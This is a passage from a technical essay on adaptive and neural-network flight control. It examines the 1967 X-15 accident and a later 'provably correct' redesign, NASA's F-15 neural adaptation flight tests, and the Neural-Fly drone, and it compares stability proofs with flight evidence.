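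Including the mismatch $v - u$ in the reconstruction error makes the usual assumption of a fixed bound hard to justify. For a sinusoidal command at $1/\tau$ radians per second, the mismatch has 71 percent of the command's amplitude. The controller produces that command, and faster learning makes it change faster. Assuming a bound on the error in advance therefore assumes much of what the proof was supposed to establish.

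The lag also puts a ceiling on the learning rate. Take the boat near a constant speed with one active bump of height 1. The network's output is then $\gamma$ times the integral of the error, so this adaptive controller is itself a PI controller. With the lag included, the error obeys

$$\tau\dddot{e} + \ddot{e} + k\dot{e} + \gamma e = 0,$$

which is stable only if $\gamma < k/\tau$. For $k = 20$ and the quadrotor's rotor lag of 0.01 seconds, the ceiling is 2,000. The textbook's rate of 30 is far below it, but the rate of about 3,300 that would have brought the leakage bound down to 0.1 is not. Strong leakage of $\sigma = 0.1$ would keep even that loop stable, whereas $\sigma = 0.001$ would not.

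Giving the network past commands can partly make up for leaving the propeller's dynamics out of the model, because those commands indicate how far the propeller has spun up. Kim and colleagues use past commands this way when the output doesn't reveal every state. The designer must choose how much command history to include and must still bound any remaining mismatch.

*Adaptive Control for General Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (Li, 2026) analyses a controller of this kind, whose model can be a deep network. The theorem assumes that the unmodelled effect at each step is at most $\delta(1 + s)$, where $s$ is the size of the recent outputs and inputs. It guarantees stability if $\delta$ is below some threshold. The long-run average of the squared tracking error then exceeds the noise level by at most a constant times $\delta^{4/(d+2)}$, where $d$ is the number of adjustable parameters.

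Halving this bound requires reducing the unmodelled dynamics 19-fold with 15 parameters, and by a factor of about $10^{75}$ with 1,000 parameters. The bound may be very pessimistic, but adding neurons does not improve it. Li notes that a deeper or wider network may fit the plant better while lowering the threshold on $\delta$, and leaves the size of that trade-off to future research.

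## The X-15 crash of 1967, and a later "provably correct" redesign

Rohrs and colleagues demonstrated their instabilities in simulation. An adaptive controller had oscillated violently on a real aircraft, the X-15 rocket plane, fifteen years before they presented that work. The oscillation occurred in the last seconds of a flight that killed the pilot, Major Michael Adams. Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, call the crash the only aerospace flight accident to involve the loss of crew on a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system.

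The X-15's controller had no neural network, and nobody had proved it stable. In 2008 three control engineers published a redesign with a Lyapunov proof and concluded that the redesigned controller would have flown the mission safely. The flight records make it possible to check how much of the accident such a proof could have covered.

### A gain that rises until the loop oscillates

A B-52 bomber carried the X-15 to 45,000 feet (14 kilometres) and released it. The X-15 could then climb above 350,000 feet, where the air is too thin for control surfaces to work and small rockets called reaction jets have to turn the aircraft. As the X-15 descended, the control surfaces quickly became effective again. A feedback gain high enough for thin air would make the control loop oscillate in the denser air lower down.

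The third X-15 carried Honeywell's MH-96, a flight control system that adjusted its own gains. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) describes how it worked. In pitch and roll, a simple model converted the pilot's stick movement into a desired rate of rotation. The MH-96 then moved the control surfaces, with a gain $k$, to reduce the difference between the desired and measured rates. If $b$ is the effect of the surfaces, the aircraft responds the same way in all flight conditions as long as $bk$ stays constant.

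The MH-96 kept $bk$ roughly constant without measuring $b$. It raised $k$ until the loop was about to oscillate, which happens at a value of $bk$ that depends mainly on the lag in the actuators. A filter picked out motion near the frequency of that oscillation, and a circuit compared its size with a threshold. In the notation of Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, the circuit's input is

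$$y = |G_f(s)\,\delta_{ad}| - k_{set},$$

where $\delta_{ad}$ is the controller's output, $G_f$ the filter and $k_{set}$ the threshold. The gain rose while $y$ was negative and fell while it was positive.

The MH-96 flew 65 times from December 1961 and had only two persistent failures, one of which the pilot noticed. Pilots rated it above the fixed-gain systems in the other two X-15s for flight outside the atmosphere and for re-entry, and about equal to them elsewhere. On a ground simulator, engineers changed the aircraft's aerodynamics until nobody could fly it unaided, but it still handled acceptably with the MH-96.

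But the gain often missed its critical value. Thompson and Welsh explain in *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems* that turbulence, electrical noise and the pilot's movements all contain some signal at the filter's frequency, so they drove the gain too low. A large, slow command saturated the electronics and masked the small oscillation that should have lowered the gain, so the gain rose past the critical value.

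Once the loop was unstable, the oscillation grew until the surfaces reached their maximum speed of 26 degrees per second. A surface that cannot keep up with its command moves in a sawtooth and falls behind. For a command that swings by $A$ degrees either way at angular frequency $\omega$, fast enough to keep the surface at its maximum speed $R$ throughout, the lag $\varphi$ satisfies

$$\cos\varphi = \frac{\pi R}{2A\omega}.$$

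If the command swings 20 degrees either way every 1.5 seconds, the surface moves only about 10 degrees either way and lags by about 60 degrees. Smaller, slower commands produce no such lag, so an analysis of small motions misses it. As the oscillation grows, the surface moves through a smaller fraction of the commanded angle, and the motion can settle into a limit cycle, an oscillation of constant size.

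The X-15 was especially vulnerable because the same two tail surfaces controlled pitch and roll. NASA reports that on two flights the pitch axis used up all the available control, leaving the aircraft briefly uncontrollable in roll. *Investigation of Stability and Control Shortcomings of the North American X-15* (Lorenzo, Grandhi and Takahashi, 2025) also reports that the system often reached its rate limits and oscillated in flight.

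### The flight of 15 November 1967

*The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, by Barshi, Statler and Orr, describes the flight second by second. One minute after release, at about 90,000 feet, the motor of an experimental probe in the right wingtip pod began to arc. The probe had never operated on a high-altitude flight, and nobody had tested its motor for those conditions. The arcing disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for nearly three minutes. Warning lights for the flight-data computer and instruments came on within half a minute.

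The noise drove the MH-96's gains down. In thick air this would have mattered little, but the system also used the gain to switch the reaction jets on and off. It armed them when the average gain passed 90 percent and disarmed them below 60 percent, on the reasoning that a high gain meant thin air. Thompson and Welsh show from the recorded data that the automatic jets were therefore off for most of the time above the atmosphere. Adams had no cockpit signal that they were off. Each time a manoeuvre was due, the jets had just rearmed, so the aircraft responded normally.

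During a planned wing-rocking manoeuvre, the aircraft exceeded the specified bank angles and began to drift slowly to the right. The noise then disconnected the pitch and roll servos, and Adams re-engaged them within about five seconds. Shortly after the peak of the flight, at about 261,000 feet, he switched to a separate stick that worked the jets directly.

The main attitude instrument had two modes, and Adams had selected the less common one for the experiments. Barshi and colleagues find that his control movements were consistent with reading it in the normal mode. Those movements turned the nose further from the direction of flight, until the aircraft was flying sideways and entered a spin at nearly five times the speed of sound. Popular Science's *In a Fight Between a Pilot and his Aircraft* reports that investigators considered vertigo a contributing factor. Barshi and colleagues call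 its role speculative and find no evidence that disorientation affected the boost phase or the experimental manoeuvres.

During the spin, large commands and rotation rates masked the oscillation signal, so the gains rose to their maximum. The aircraft came out of the spin after 29 seconds, upside down in a 45-degree dive, and the gains stayed at their maximum as it descended into thicker air. Seven seconds after the spin ended, the tail surfaces began swinging at their maximum speed, which left Adams without effective control in pitch or roll. The X-15 broke up 17 seconds later.

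### The redesign

Dydek and colleagues asked what would have happened with a controller based on later theory. They kept a slow outer loop that stands in for the pilot and controls speed and altitude. They replaced the MH-96 with two parts whose outputs are added together.

The first is a controller with fixed rules. The designers linearised the aircraft's equations at ten trim points (conditions of balanced flight) along the planned path. At each point they computed feedback gains that minimise a quadratic cost, and the controller changes from one set of gains to the next during the flight. It also integrates two sideways-motion signals to remove steady drift.

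The second part adapts. Near a trim point, the equations are

$$\dot{x} = Ax + B\Lambda\,\mathrm{sat}(\delta) + d,$$

where $x$ holds the angle of attack, the sideslip angle and the three rotation rates. The vector $\delta$ is the command to the surfaces, "sat" cuts it off at their limits of travel, and $d$ is a constant disturbance. The unknown matrix $\Lambda$ represents lost effectiveness. The controller adds a weighted sum of the states and a constant to the first part's command, and learns the weights by the usual kind of Lyapunov law. An additional term pulls the weights back if they grow beyond a chosen size.

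Like Kim's hedging method, the redesign avoids adapting to the missing deflection when a control surface saturates. It estimates how much of the tracking error comes from that missing deflection and adapts only to the rest.

This protects the learning but cannot make up for the missing control authority. For the unstable plant $\dot{x} = x + \lambda u$ with $|u| \le 1$, if $x$ exceeds $\lambda$, no controller can stop it from growing without bound. Reducing $\lambda$ from 1 to 0.2 therefore shrinks the recoverable range by a factor of five. Where the aircraft is unstable without control, any guarantee that accounts for saturation must restrict the initial state.

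The update law also needs the sign of $\Lambda$, for the reason that Nussbaum's problem made plain. A fault on one tail surface is less simple than it looks here, because the linear model uses combined elevator and aileron commands, the average of the two deflections and half their difference. If one surface keeps only 20 percent of its effect, these commands meet the matrix

$$\begin{bmatrix} 0.6 & 0.4 \\ 0.4 & 0.6 \end{bmatrix}.$$

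A pure pitch command now also rolls the aircraft. The matrix has eigenvalues of 1 and 0.2, both positive, so the condition for several inputs still holds, but a reversed control surface would violate it. The 2008 paper refers to a companion paper for the stability proof.

### The simulated accident

Dydek and colleagues simulated the full nonlinear motion of the aircraft and reconstructed the MH-96 from published descriptions. In simulations with no fault, both controllers followed the planned path well. With the MH-96, the altitude error was generally below 1 percent of the peak altitude and the speed error below 3 percent of the top speed.

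The simulation modeled the electrical disturbance as an 80 percent loss of effectiveness on the right tail surface, beginning 80 seconds into the run. The damaged surface could then contribute no more than the equivalent of 6 degrees of deflection, down from 30. Under the MH-96, the heading drifted and hovered around 15 degrees, as in the accounts of the accident. The aircraft left its path near the peak of its trajectory and spun down, while the gain system showed a limit cycle. The redesign completed the mission with performance comparable to its fault-free run, although its commands stayed at or near the surfaces' limits for long periods.

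The paper lists nine events in the accident. The authors say they could not reproduce some of them, such as the excessive wing-rocking and the recovery from the spin, but observed all the others. They attribute the recovery to the pilot's recovery techniques, which their controller did not include.

The simulation's failure to reproduce the recovery matters more than the paper suggests, because the real aircraft's fatal oscillation began after it recovered. The simulated aircraft never came out of its dive. The run continued to ground level at 385 seconds, although according to the paper the model had probably lost its accuracy well before then. The real aircraft broke up after 287 seconds, at 60,000 feet or a little above.

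A larger difficulty is that Dydek and colleagues chose a fault, a lasting loss of effectiveness on one tail surface, that neither Thompson and Welsh nor Barshi and colleagues report. Dydek and colleagues write that recorded data from the crash is unavailable, and they rely on a reconstruction from radio transcripts. But Thompson and Welsh had published recordings of the altitude, attitude, servo position and pitch gain in 1970, and these show the noise acting on the gains.

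The simulation therefore shows that one invented fault could have produced a broadly similar descent. The 2008 paper makes no stronger claim, referring only to conditions that "may have led to the crash", and *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, 2010) describes what "might have led" to it.

### "All of the 200 flights"

The same 2008 paper also claims to show that, with today's controllers, all 200 X-15 flights "would have been performed safely, without incident". *Guaranteed Margins and Performance for an Adaptive Flight Control System* (Dydek, 2007) makes the claim in nearly the same words.

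The evidence for the redesign is two simulated runs on one planned path, one with a fault and one without. Of the 199 X-15 flights, 134 used aircraft without the MH-96. The programme had another serious accident in November 1962, when the second X-15 had engine trouble that better pitch and roll control would not have fixed. It overturned in an emergency landing and badly injured its pilot, John McKay.

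Even for the flight of 1967, the theorem's assumptions are hard to meet.

- **Linearised dynamics.** The equations hold near trim points along the planned path. An aircraft flying sideways or spinning is far from all of them.
- **A fault that scales the command.** The theorem covers a surface that loses part of its effect and keeps the right sign. For the seconds in which the noise disconnected the servos, the controller had no effect in pitch or roll at all.
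- **Measured states.** The controller needs the angle of attack and the sideslip angle. NASA describes both readings as unreliable at high altitude. On this flight, Adams had also switched their source to the flight-data computer while its warning light was on.
- **Known limits.** The designer must know the surfaces' limits of travel and choose a bound for the weights.

The simulation is less restrictive than the theorem, since its aerodynamics vary with speed and angle of attack. But it omits the reaction jets and the dynamics of the rate sensors. Its four control inputs are thrust, the two tail surfaces and a rudder. The paper describes the rudder as a large ventral one, below the tail, whereas the *X-15 Flight Request* for Adams's mission, dated two weeks before the crash, specifies "Ventral OFF". That may only be loose wording in the paper.

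The actuator model limits how far the tail surfaces can travel but not how fast. With the modelled natural frequency of 90 hertz, a surface could swing from one 30-degree stop to the other in about a hundredth of a second. At 26 degrees per second, the same swing would take 2.3 seconds. The redesign was therefore never tested against the lag that caused the real oscillation, and it spent much of its successful run near the limits of travel. *Adaptive Flight Control in the Presence of Limits on Magnitude and Rate* (2019) later treated both limits together. In its F-16 simulation, a controller that enforced the limits without modifying the error model and update law to account for them was unstable.

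The 2008 paper does not report how the redesign handles the fault with its adaptive part switched off. The redesign measures more states than the MH-96 and coordinates the axes, so its success may be due as much to better non-adaptive control as to adaptation.

### Comparing the two explanations

*The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) emphasizes failures of electrical power, flight control and instrumentation, and how these shaped the pilot's decisions. Barshi and colleagues later concluded that the arcing started the accident, and that the aircraft would very likely have been recoverable if ground control had ended the mission when it had clear signs of malfunction. Ground controllers had seen all the telemetry become erratic and had acknowledged the warning lights, but about half a minute before the spin they told Adams the aircraft was in "real good shape".

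This explanation fits the records better than a damaged tail surface does, but it doesn't clear the controller. Barshi and colleagues attribute the final destruction to loads from the MH-96's limit cycle, a known tendency, and think disengaging the system would probably have prevented it. Thompson and Welsh, who also refuse to blame the adaptive concept alone, write that it "cannot be absolved". The MH-96 was therefore weak under either explanation. Dydek and colleagues are right that it lacked any analysis showing where it would stay stable.

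| What went wrong | Could a guarantee about the control loop have covered it? |
|---|---|
| Nobody tested the probe's motor for high altitude | No |
| Noise lowered the gains and switched off the jets | Yes, if the theorem included the noise and the switching logic |
| The servos disconnected for a few seconds | Only by limiting the error that could build up meanwhile |
| Adams misread the display and turned the aircraft by hand | No, because the manual jets bypassed the loop |
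| Ground control did not pass on the signs of trouble | No |
| The aircraft spun | Only with a model valid far from balanced flight |
| The surfaces went into a limit cycle | Yes, if the theorem included their maximum speed and shared use |

The last row is the strongest case for a proof. An upper limit on the gain, as in the later design by Hussain and colleagues, might have prevented the oscillation. The MH-96 already had an upper limit, but it was a single value, high enough for thin air and too high for the dive. A safe limit would have had to fall as the air thickened, so the controller would have needed the kind of air measurement its designers had hoped to avoid.

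Engineers could also have analyzed the limit cycle with the methods of the 1960s. NASA (2015) reports that Orr explained it with describing functions, which approximate a nonlinear part by its response to a sine wave, as in the lag formula above. "If today's designers relied only on simulation, they may not have found this case," Orr said. NASA applied the lessons to the adaptive part of the Space Launch System's autopilot, which raises the overall gain of a fixed controller when the tracking error is excessive and lowers it when it detects unwanted oscillation. Its designers tied the adaptive part directly to classical stability margins, and in 2013 NASA tested it on more than 100 simulated launch trajectories aboard an F/A-18.

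## NASA's flight tests of neural adaptation on an F-15

The X-15 redesign was tested only in simulation, but NASA was already flying neural networks on a piloted aircraft. Its Intelligent Flight Control System programme ran from 1999 to 2009 on a heavily modified F-15 and aimed to develop a controller that could help a pilot land a damaged aircraft safely.

In the first phase, networks estimated the aircraft's stability and control derivatives, the coefficients that relate its forces and moments to its motion and its control surfaces. *Flight Test of an Intelligent Flight-Control System* describes a control law that computed its gains from these estimates during flight. The first networks were trained on the ground, and their weights were then fixed. By the time NASA (2003) announced in September that it had completed a series of evaluation flights, a network could also correct the estimates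 during flight. Emami and colleagues point out that the flight controls did not make full use of the corrected model.

Flight tests for the second phase began in 2006. The neural networks learned from the tracking error and directly changed the commands to the control surfaces, without a separate step to identify the failure first.

### Dynamic inversion and its error

The second-phase controller used dynamic inversion, which means solving the aircraft's equations of motion backwards. Take pitch alone, with $q$ for the pitch rate and $\delta$ for the deflection of the stabilators, the two movable tail surfaces that provide most of the control in pitch and roll. If $\dot{q} = aq + b\delta$ and the controller wants an acceleration $\nu$, it commands

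$$\delta = \frac{\nu - aq}{b}.$$

With correct values of $a$ and $b$, the aircraft then accelerates at exactly $\nu$. A reference model converts the pilot's stick movement into a desired motion. A PID controller, which is a PI controller that also responds to the error's rate of change, corrects the remaining error. The pilot should feel that the aircraft behaves like the reference model.

Now suppose that the left stabilator jams. The pitch effect $b$ falls by half, but the controller still divides by the old value, so the aircraft obeys

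$$\dot{q} = \nu + \frac{aq - \nu}{2}.$$

The second term is the inversion error, which the network has to learn and cancel. To get an acceleration $\nu_d$, the controller must command $2\nu_d - aq$. The network therefore has to add $\nu_d$ a second time, which requires a weight of magnitude 1 on that input.

The F-15's three networks had 7 inputs for pitch, 6 for roll and 10 for yaw, with one weight per input. Their designers had removed the products of inputs that this type of network normally contains, to speed up learning and simplify the analysis. Each network was therefore just a weighted sum of measured signals and commands, so universal approximation did not apply. The update law included e-modification, a form of leakage that fades as the tracking error shrinks.

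NASA also capped the weights for safety. *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project* (Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, 2007) reports that the weight on the pitch command generally reached its cap of 0.5 in formation flight. In the one-axis example, a weight of 0.5 restores only three-quarters of the desired acceleration if the command enters the network unscaled, and the PID controller has to supply the rest.

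### What the theorem covers

NASA's papers cite a proof by Rysdyk and Calise that the tracking error and the weights stay bounded. The journal version, *Robust Nonlinear Adaptive Flight Control for Consistent Handling Qualities* (2005), applies the design to a simulated tiltrotor. The proof assumes that the contraction condition on the input gain holds, that the designer knows a limit on the ideal weights, and that the external command and its first two derivatives are bounded. It also requires the initial errors to lie inside a set that shrinks as the commands grow.

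A jammed stabilator does not necessarily violate the contraction condition. When the remaining stabilator pitches the aircraft, it also rolls it, but the ailerons can cancel the roll. In a simple model with only pitch and roll, each pass after the first multiplies the error in the guessed command by $(1+\rho)/2$, where $\rho$ is the share of roll control that the stabilators normally supply. This factor is below 1 as long as the ailerons normally supply some of the roll control.

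The theorem also does not account for two features of the flown controller. Each weight had its own dead zone, and signals took four or five computing steps, or 0.05 to 0.06 seconds, to travel between the network's computer and the flight computer.

Rysdyk and Calise claim more than boundedness. They argue that Lyapunov stability "offers a guarantee" of the performance required by a military standard for handling qualities if the aircraft follows the reference model at the frequencies relevant to handling, from 0.2 to 6 radians per second. That condition assumes most of what a pilot would want guaranteed. Their theorem bounds the tracking error, but it doesn't show that the error is small enough at those frequencies for the aircraft to feel like the reference model to the pilot.

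### A jammed stabilator and two pilots

The test software could freeze the left stabilator at its trim position, or at 2 or 4 degrees from it. With the stabilator frozen and no adaptation, moving the stick fore and aft produced more roll than pitch. Two pilots flew close formation with an F-18 and rated the F-15's handling on the Cooper-Harper scale, which runs from 1 for excellent to 10 for uncontrollable. Ratings of 1 to 3 count as Level 1, 4 to 6 as Level 2, and 7 to 9 as Level 3. The pilots also rated, on a scale where 1 is best, any tendency toward pilot-induced oscillation, which occurs when the pilot's corrections are out of step with the aircraft's motion and keep it oscillating.

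Bosworth and Williams-Hayes report these ratings for fine tracking. Where Pilot B rated the two axes separately, pitch comes first and roll second.

| Stabilator position | Pilot | Handling, network off | Handling, network on | Oscillation, network off | Oscillation, network on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trim | A | 3 (5 on an earlier flight) | 3 | 3 (4 on an earlier flight) | 4, improving to 3 |
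| Trim | B | 4 | 4 / 7 | 4 | 2 / 4 |
| 2 degrees from trim | A | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 degrees from trim | B | 3 | 4 / 7 | 2 | 2 / 5 |
| 4 degrees from trim | A | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 degrees from trim | B | 3 | 4 / 4 | 2 | 2 / 2 |

Pilot A's flight with the stabilator 2 degrees from trim was the best case. The network made the aircraft respond faster in pitch, moving the peak of its response from about 2.1 to nearly 3 radians per second, and it reduced unwanted roll by about 30 percent near that frequency. "I don't feel the coupling," the pilot said. Pilot B, with the same failure, got into a roll oscillation and gave a Level 3 rating.

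The network did not always help in pitch either. In *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System* (2006), Bomben, Smolka and colleagues also report a harder task in which pilots tracked an F-18 through a 3 g turn. With the stabilator 2 degrees from trim, switching the network on worsened Pilot B's fine-tracking rating in pitch from 2.5 to 6. Pilot A, however, found it easier to move onto the target with the network on. Overall, Bomben and colleagues concluded that the network gave some relief from the coupling but made the aircraft much more prone to pitch oscillation.

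Two pilots and a handful of ratings are too few to establish an average effect, and the pilots were also learning. Pilot A rated the trim failure 5 at first and 3 on a later flight, with the network off both times. Without realising it, the pilot had begun to move the stick diagonally to cancel the roll. This made a fair comparison harder, and it may also have affected the network's learning, as Bosworth and Williams-Hayes note. If pitch and roll commands always rise and fall together, no one can tell from the data which of them caused an error. This is the same lack of excitation as in Anderson's example, but here it came from the way the pilot had learned to compensate.

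### A clearer benefit when the aircraft lost stability

The programme's other simulated failure involved the canards, small movable surfaces ahead of the wing. They normally move with the angle of attack to keep the aircraft stable. NASA multiplied this response by a factor below 1, and eventually by a negative factor, so that the canards destabilised the aircraft. At a factor of −0.5, the network improved both pilots' fine-tracking ratings in formation flight, from 3 to 2 for Pilot A and from 4 to 2 for Pilot B.

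*Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft* (Bosworth, 2008) reports how adaptation affected stability at larger factors. At a factor of −1.5, the pitch loop without adaptation would have become unstable if its gain had fallen by about 18 percent. With adaptation, it could tolerate a fall of about 44 percent. The phase margin, the extra phase lag the loop can tolerate, rose from 17 to 46 degrees. These measurements are the programme's strongest evidence for neural adaptation because they don't depend on a pilot's opinion.

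However, the weights kept changing and raised the loop gain further. When the pilot repeated a test after the usual series of manoeuvres, moving the stick back and forth faster and faster, the aircraft followed the reference model better, but its response began to peak near 15 radians per second and the stability margin at high frequencies shrank. The update law reduces the tracking error but does not measure the stability margin, so it can improve tracking while reducing the margin. Bosworth suggested building the margin into the adaptation.

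### Why a bounded error allows an oscillation

Bosworth and Williams-Hayes traced Pilot B's roll oscillation mainly to one weight, which fed roll commands into the pitch axis. That weight reduced the unwanted pitching but distorted the roll response at 4 to 5 radians per second and above. In their linear model, changing a second weight from −0.15 to −0.50 restored a normal roll response without apparent drawback.

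The second weight had not adapted because the error stayed inside its dead zone, even during the roll oscillation. Engineers had set each dead zone at 120 percent of the errors that a healthy aircraft showed in moderately aggressive manoeuvres, and formation flight is mostly a pitch task.

An oscillation like this is compatible with the theorem, which treats the pilot's command as an external signal. In formation flight, the command depends on what the aircraft has just done. Suppose that the pilot commands a roll rate of $K$ times the error in bank angle $\varphi$, after a reaction delay of 0.25 seconds, and that the reference model responds with a time constant of 0.25 seconds. If the aircraft follows the reference model perfectly, then

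$$0.25\,\ddot{\varphi}(t) + \dot{\varphi}(t) = -K\varphi(t - 0.25).$$

When $K$ exceeds about 4.5 per second, the bank angle oscillates with growing amplitude until the stick reaches its stops. The stops keep the command bounded, and the tracking error is zero throughout. The controller therefore satisfies the theorem's guarantees even though the pilot cannot hold formation.

Extra lag in the aircraft makes such an oscillation easier to start. If the aircraft responds 0.1 seconds later than the reference model, the limit on $K$ falls to about 3.4. At that limit, a roll rate that oscillates by ±5 degrees per second gives a tracking error of only about 1.4 degrees per second, which an ultimate bound of ordinary size would allow.

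The pilot is a second adaptive element in the loop. A pilot who needs more precision makes stronger corrections, which raises $K$, and one who feels an oscillation may back off. After a tracking test with the trim failure, Pilot B reported no tendency to oscillate when flying less aggressively. A theorem that ruled out these oscillations would need a model of the pilot with limits on gain and delay.

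Handling-qualities engineers use a more direct test, which checks whether the aircraft's frequency response stays inside an envelope around the reference model's response. Pilots cannot notice added dynamics that stay inside this envelope. In Pilot A's best case, the network moved the pitch response closer to the envelope but not into it.

### Five changes, and where they came from

NASA revised the controller and flew it again. *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws* (Burken, Hanson and colleagues, 2009) describes five changes.

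| Change | NASA's reason | Did the boundedness proof call for it? |
|---|---|---|
| The PID controller's output is no longer a network input | It drove the weights toward high gains, and delays then caused oscillation | No, the proof allows this input |
| One dead zone per axis replaces one per weight | In flight, some weights learned while others stayed frozen | Not this proof, though the usual argument for dead zones needs it |
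| The sideslip angle drives learning in yaw | Sideslip persisted after stabilator failures | No |
| Learning slows during large commands | Fast learning caused large transients in aggressive manoeuvres | Partly, since Rysdyk and Calise had noted that larger commands may require slower learning |
| Every weight decays slightly at each step | To prevent overfitting | No, because e-modification already bounded the weights |

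The first change removed a problem similar to the one Rohrs and colleagues described. The PID output and the signal that drives the learning are computed from the same tracking error, so they usually have the same sign. Their product is therefore positive most of the time, and the weight grows in one direction. The delay between the two computers causes an error to persist even in a healthy loop, and the growing weight eventually makes the aircraft oscillate. The oscillation adds to the error, which makes the weight grow faster. Rysdyk and Calise's design gives the network the full acceleration command, which includes the PID output. This is consistent with their proof because the proof includes no delay.

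The original dead zones had departed from the theory, and flight tests led to a change that brought them back in line with it. In the ideal proof, the update law cancels the terms for all the weights together. If weight $i$ is frozen while the error is still large, the term $-\tilde{w}_i\mu_i e$ remains in $\dot{V}$ and can make $V$ rise. A single dead zone freezes all the weights in an axis at once, when the error is small. NASA gave simplicity and flight performance as its reasons for the change. The new roll threshold, an error of 2 degrees per second, let much more information through, but the 1.4-degree error in the example above would still fall inside the dead zone.

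Weight decay is the discrete-time form of ordinary leakage. Burken and colleagues cite a pattern-classification textbook to justify it and say that no principle ensures an improvement. Control theory offers a reason to prefer it to e-modification alone, which does not shrink oversized weights when the error is zero. The drawback is that the controller gradually loses what it has learned. At the F-15's 80 updates per second, a decay factor of 0.999 (chosen here for illustration) would halve a weight that is not being updated by learning in about nine seconds.

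The revised controller performed better than the first. When pilots rolled the aircraft from one bank angle to another with the left stabilator jammed at trim, the largest roll-rate error was about 14 degrees per second without adaptation, about the same or worse with the first network, and 7 with the revised one. The average handling rating for fine tracking in formation, where lower is better, was 4 without adaptation, 5 with the first network and 3 with the revised one. These averages rest on very few ratings (the 5 is the average of Pilot A's 3 and Pilot B's 7), and Burken and colleagues say that a definitive rating would need more data. NASA also made all five changes together, so the flights cannot show which mattered most.

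### Verifying software that changes in flight

NASA did not rely on the boundedness proof to keep the pilot safe. The network ran on a research computer with no duplicate, so engineers assumed it might fail in the worst way, by suddenly commanding full deflection of a control surface. Larson, Burken and colleagues simulated this failure in *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test* (2009). In the simulation, a simple monitor switched the network off when the aircraft reached 6 g, but momentum carried the aircraft to about 10.5 g.

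Their solution was a "floating limiter", a slowly moving window around the network's command. The command can change at any speed within the window, but if it stays at the edge for too long, the system reverts to conventional control. In the same simulated failure, the limiter held the aircraft to about 2.3 g. Rohrs and colleagues had recommended this kind of backup.

The team wrote a test for each software requirement and compared the results from the design model, the code generated from it and the flight hardware. These tests can show that the computer carries out the intended update law correctly, but not that the law will learn something useful after a failure that nobody tested. In one piloted simulation of the revised controller with no failure, four of the yaw weights kept growing throughout the test, although they remained small.

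Bomben and colleagues also reported that the first network needed a great deal of tuning in the piloted simulator, which they wrote "contradicts the promise of robustness for the unforeseen failure." On a slide in their 2009 presentation, Burken and colleagues asked how anyone could certify a neural network, and noted that the talk left some of its questions unanswered. In its next project, which began that year, NASA sought adaptive controllers that were easier to understand and that engineers could verify thoroughly enough for safety-critical use.

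Clearance for a research flight is much narrower than civil certification. NASA could restrict the F-15 to certain speeds and altitudes, monitor the neural network's weights from the ground, and choose the failures in advance. An airliner has to be safe without those precautions.

Regulators have so far concentrated on networks that stop learning before flight. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 concept paper on machine learning covers models whose weights are frozen at approval and defers those that keep learning in operation. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap also separates "learned" systems, which stay fixed, from "learning" systems, which change in use. In November 2025 the European agency opened a consultation on its first regulatory proposal for trustworthy AI in aviation. None of these steps established how to certify a controller like the F-15's for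 civil use. In their 2026 textbook, Emami and colleagues still describe direct adaptive control as a source of concern in critical missions.

A more established option is to certify the safeguards around the network. The industry standard ASTM F3269 describes this approach, called run-time assurance. A trusted monitor checks a complex function and switches control to a simpler one before the aircraft leaves safe limits. The floating limiter and the F-15's conventional control laws worked in much the same way. The safety case then depends mainly on the monitor and the backup, and it has to hold even if the learning controller's Lyapunov proof does not.

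## The Neural-Fly drone, and a guarantee compared with measured flight

The F-15's second-phase networks had to learn about a failure during flight. A later approach does most of the learning on the ground and leaves only a few numbers to adjust in flight. O'Connell, Shi and colleagues (2022) used it to fly a 2.5-kilogram drone in a wind tunnel. *Neural-Fly Enables Rapid Learning for Agile Flight in Strong Winds* gives both a stability theorem and detailed flight measurements, so readers can compare the two.

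### What all winds have in common

The controller has to predict the aerodynamic force $f$ that its equations leave out. Neural-Fly approximates it as a product,

$$f(x,w) \approx \phi(x)\,a(w),$$

where $w$ is the wind and $x$ contains the drone's velocity, attitude and motor commands. The function $\phi$ is a deep network, trained beforehand and fixed in flight. Its four outputs replace the boat's Gaussian bumps as basis functions. Each of the three components of the force has its own four coefficients, so the drone adjusts only 12 numbers in the air. The prediction is linear in those numbers, which lets the cancellation in the ideal proof work.

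O'Connell and colleagues prove that such a product can match any analytic (very smooth) force as closely as desired, on a bounded set of states and winds. The number of coefficients needed for an accuracy of $\epsilon$ grows no faster than $(\log(1/\epsilon))^m$, where $m$ is the number of quantities that describe the wind. A steady, uniform stream along the tunnel can be described by its speed alone, so $m$ is 1, but a turbulent gust takes many quantities to describe.

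The drone collected training data by flying random paths for two minutes in each of six steady winds, from 0 to 6.1 metres per second. These 12 minutes of flight gave 36,000 data points. Each training step uses two batches of data from the same wind. The training algorithm fits the coefficients to the first batch by least squares, then adjusts the network so that these coefficients better predict the forces in the second batch.

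This alone could produce a misleading network. A drone leans into the wind, so its pitch angle reveals roughly how hard the wind is blowing. The network could learn one function for steep angles and another for shallow ones, and fit every wind with the same coefficients. It would then predict the wrong force whenever the drone pitched steeply in light wind. To discourage this, O'Connell and colleagues train a second network, $h$, to guess from $\phi$'s outputs which of the six winds the data came from. The main network minimises

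$$\sum_{k,i}\left(\left|y_k^{(i)} - \phi(x_k^{(i)})\,a_k\right|^2 - \alpha\,\mathrm{loss}\!\left(h(\phi(x_k^{(i)})),k\right)\right),$$

where $y_k^{(i)}$ is a force measured in wind $k$. The second term rewards the main network when $h$ guesses badly. With $\alpha = 0.1$, it prevented overfitting late in training.

### Limiting the network's sensitivity

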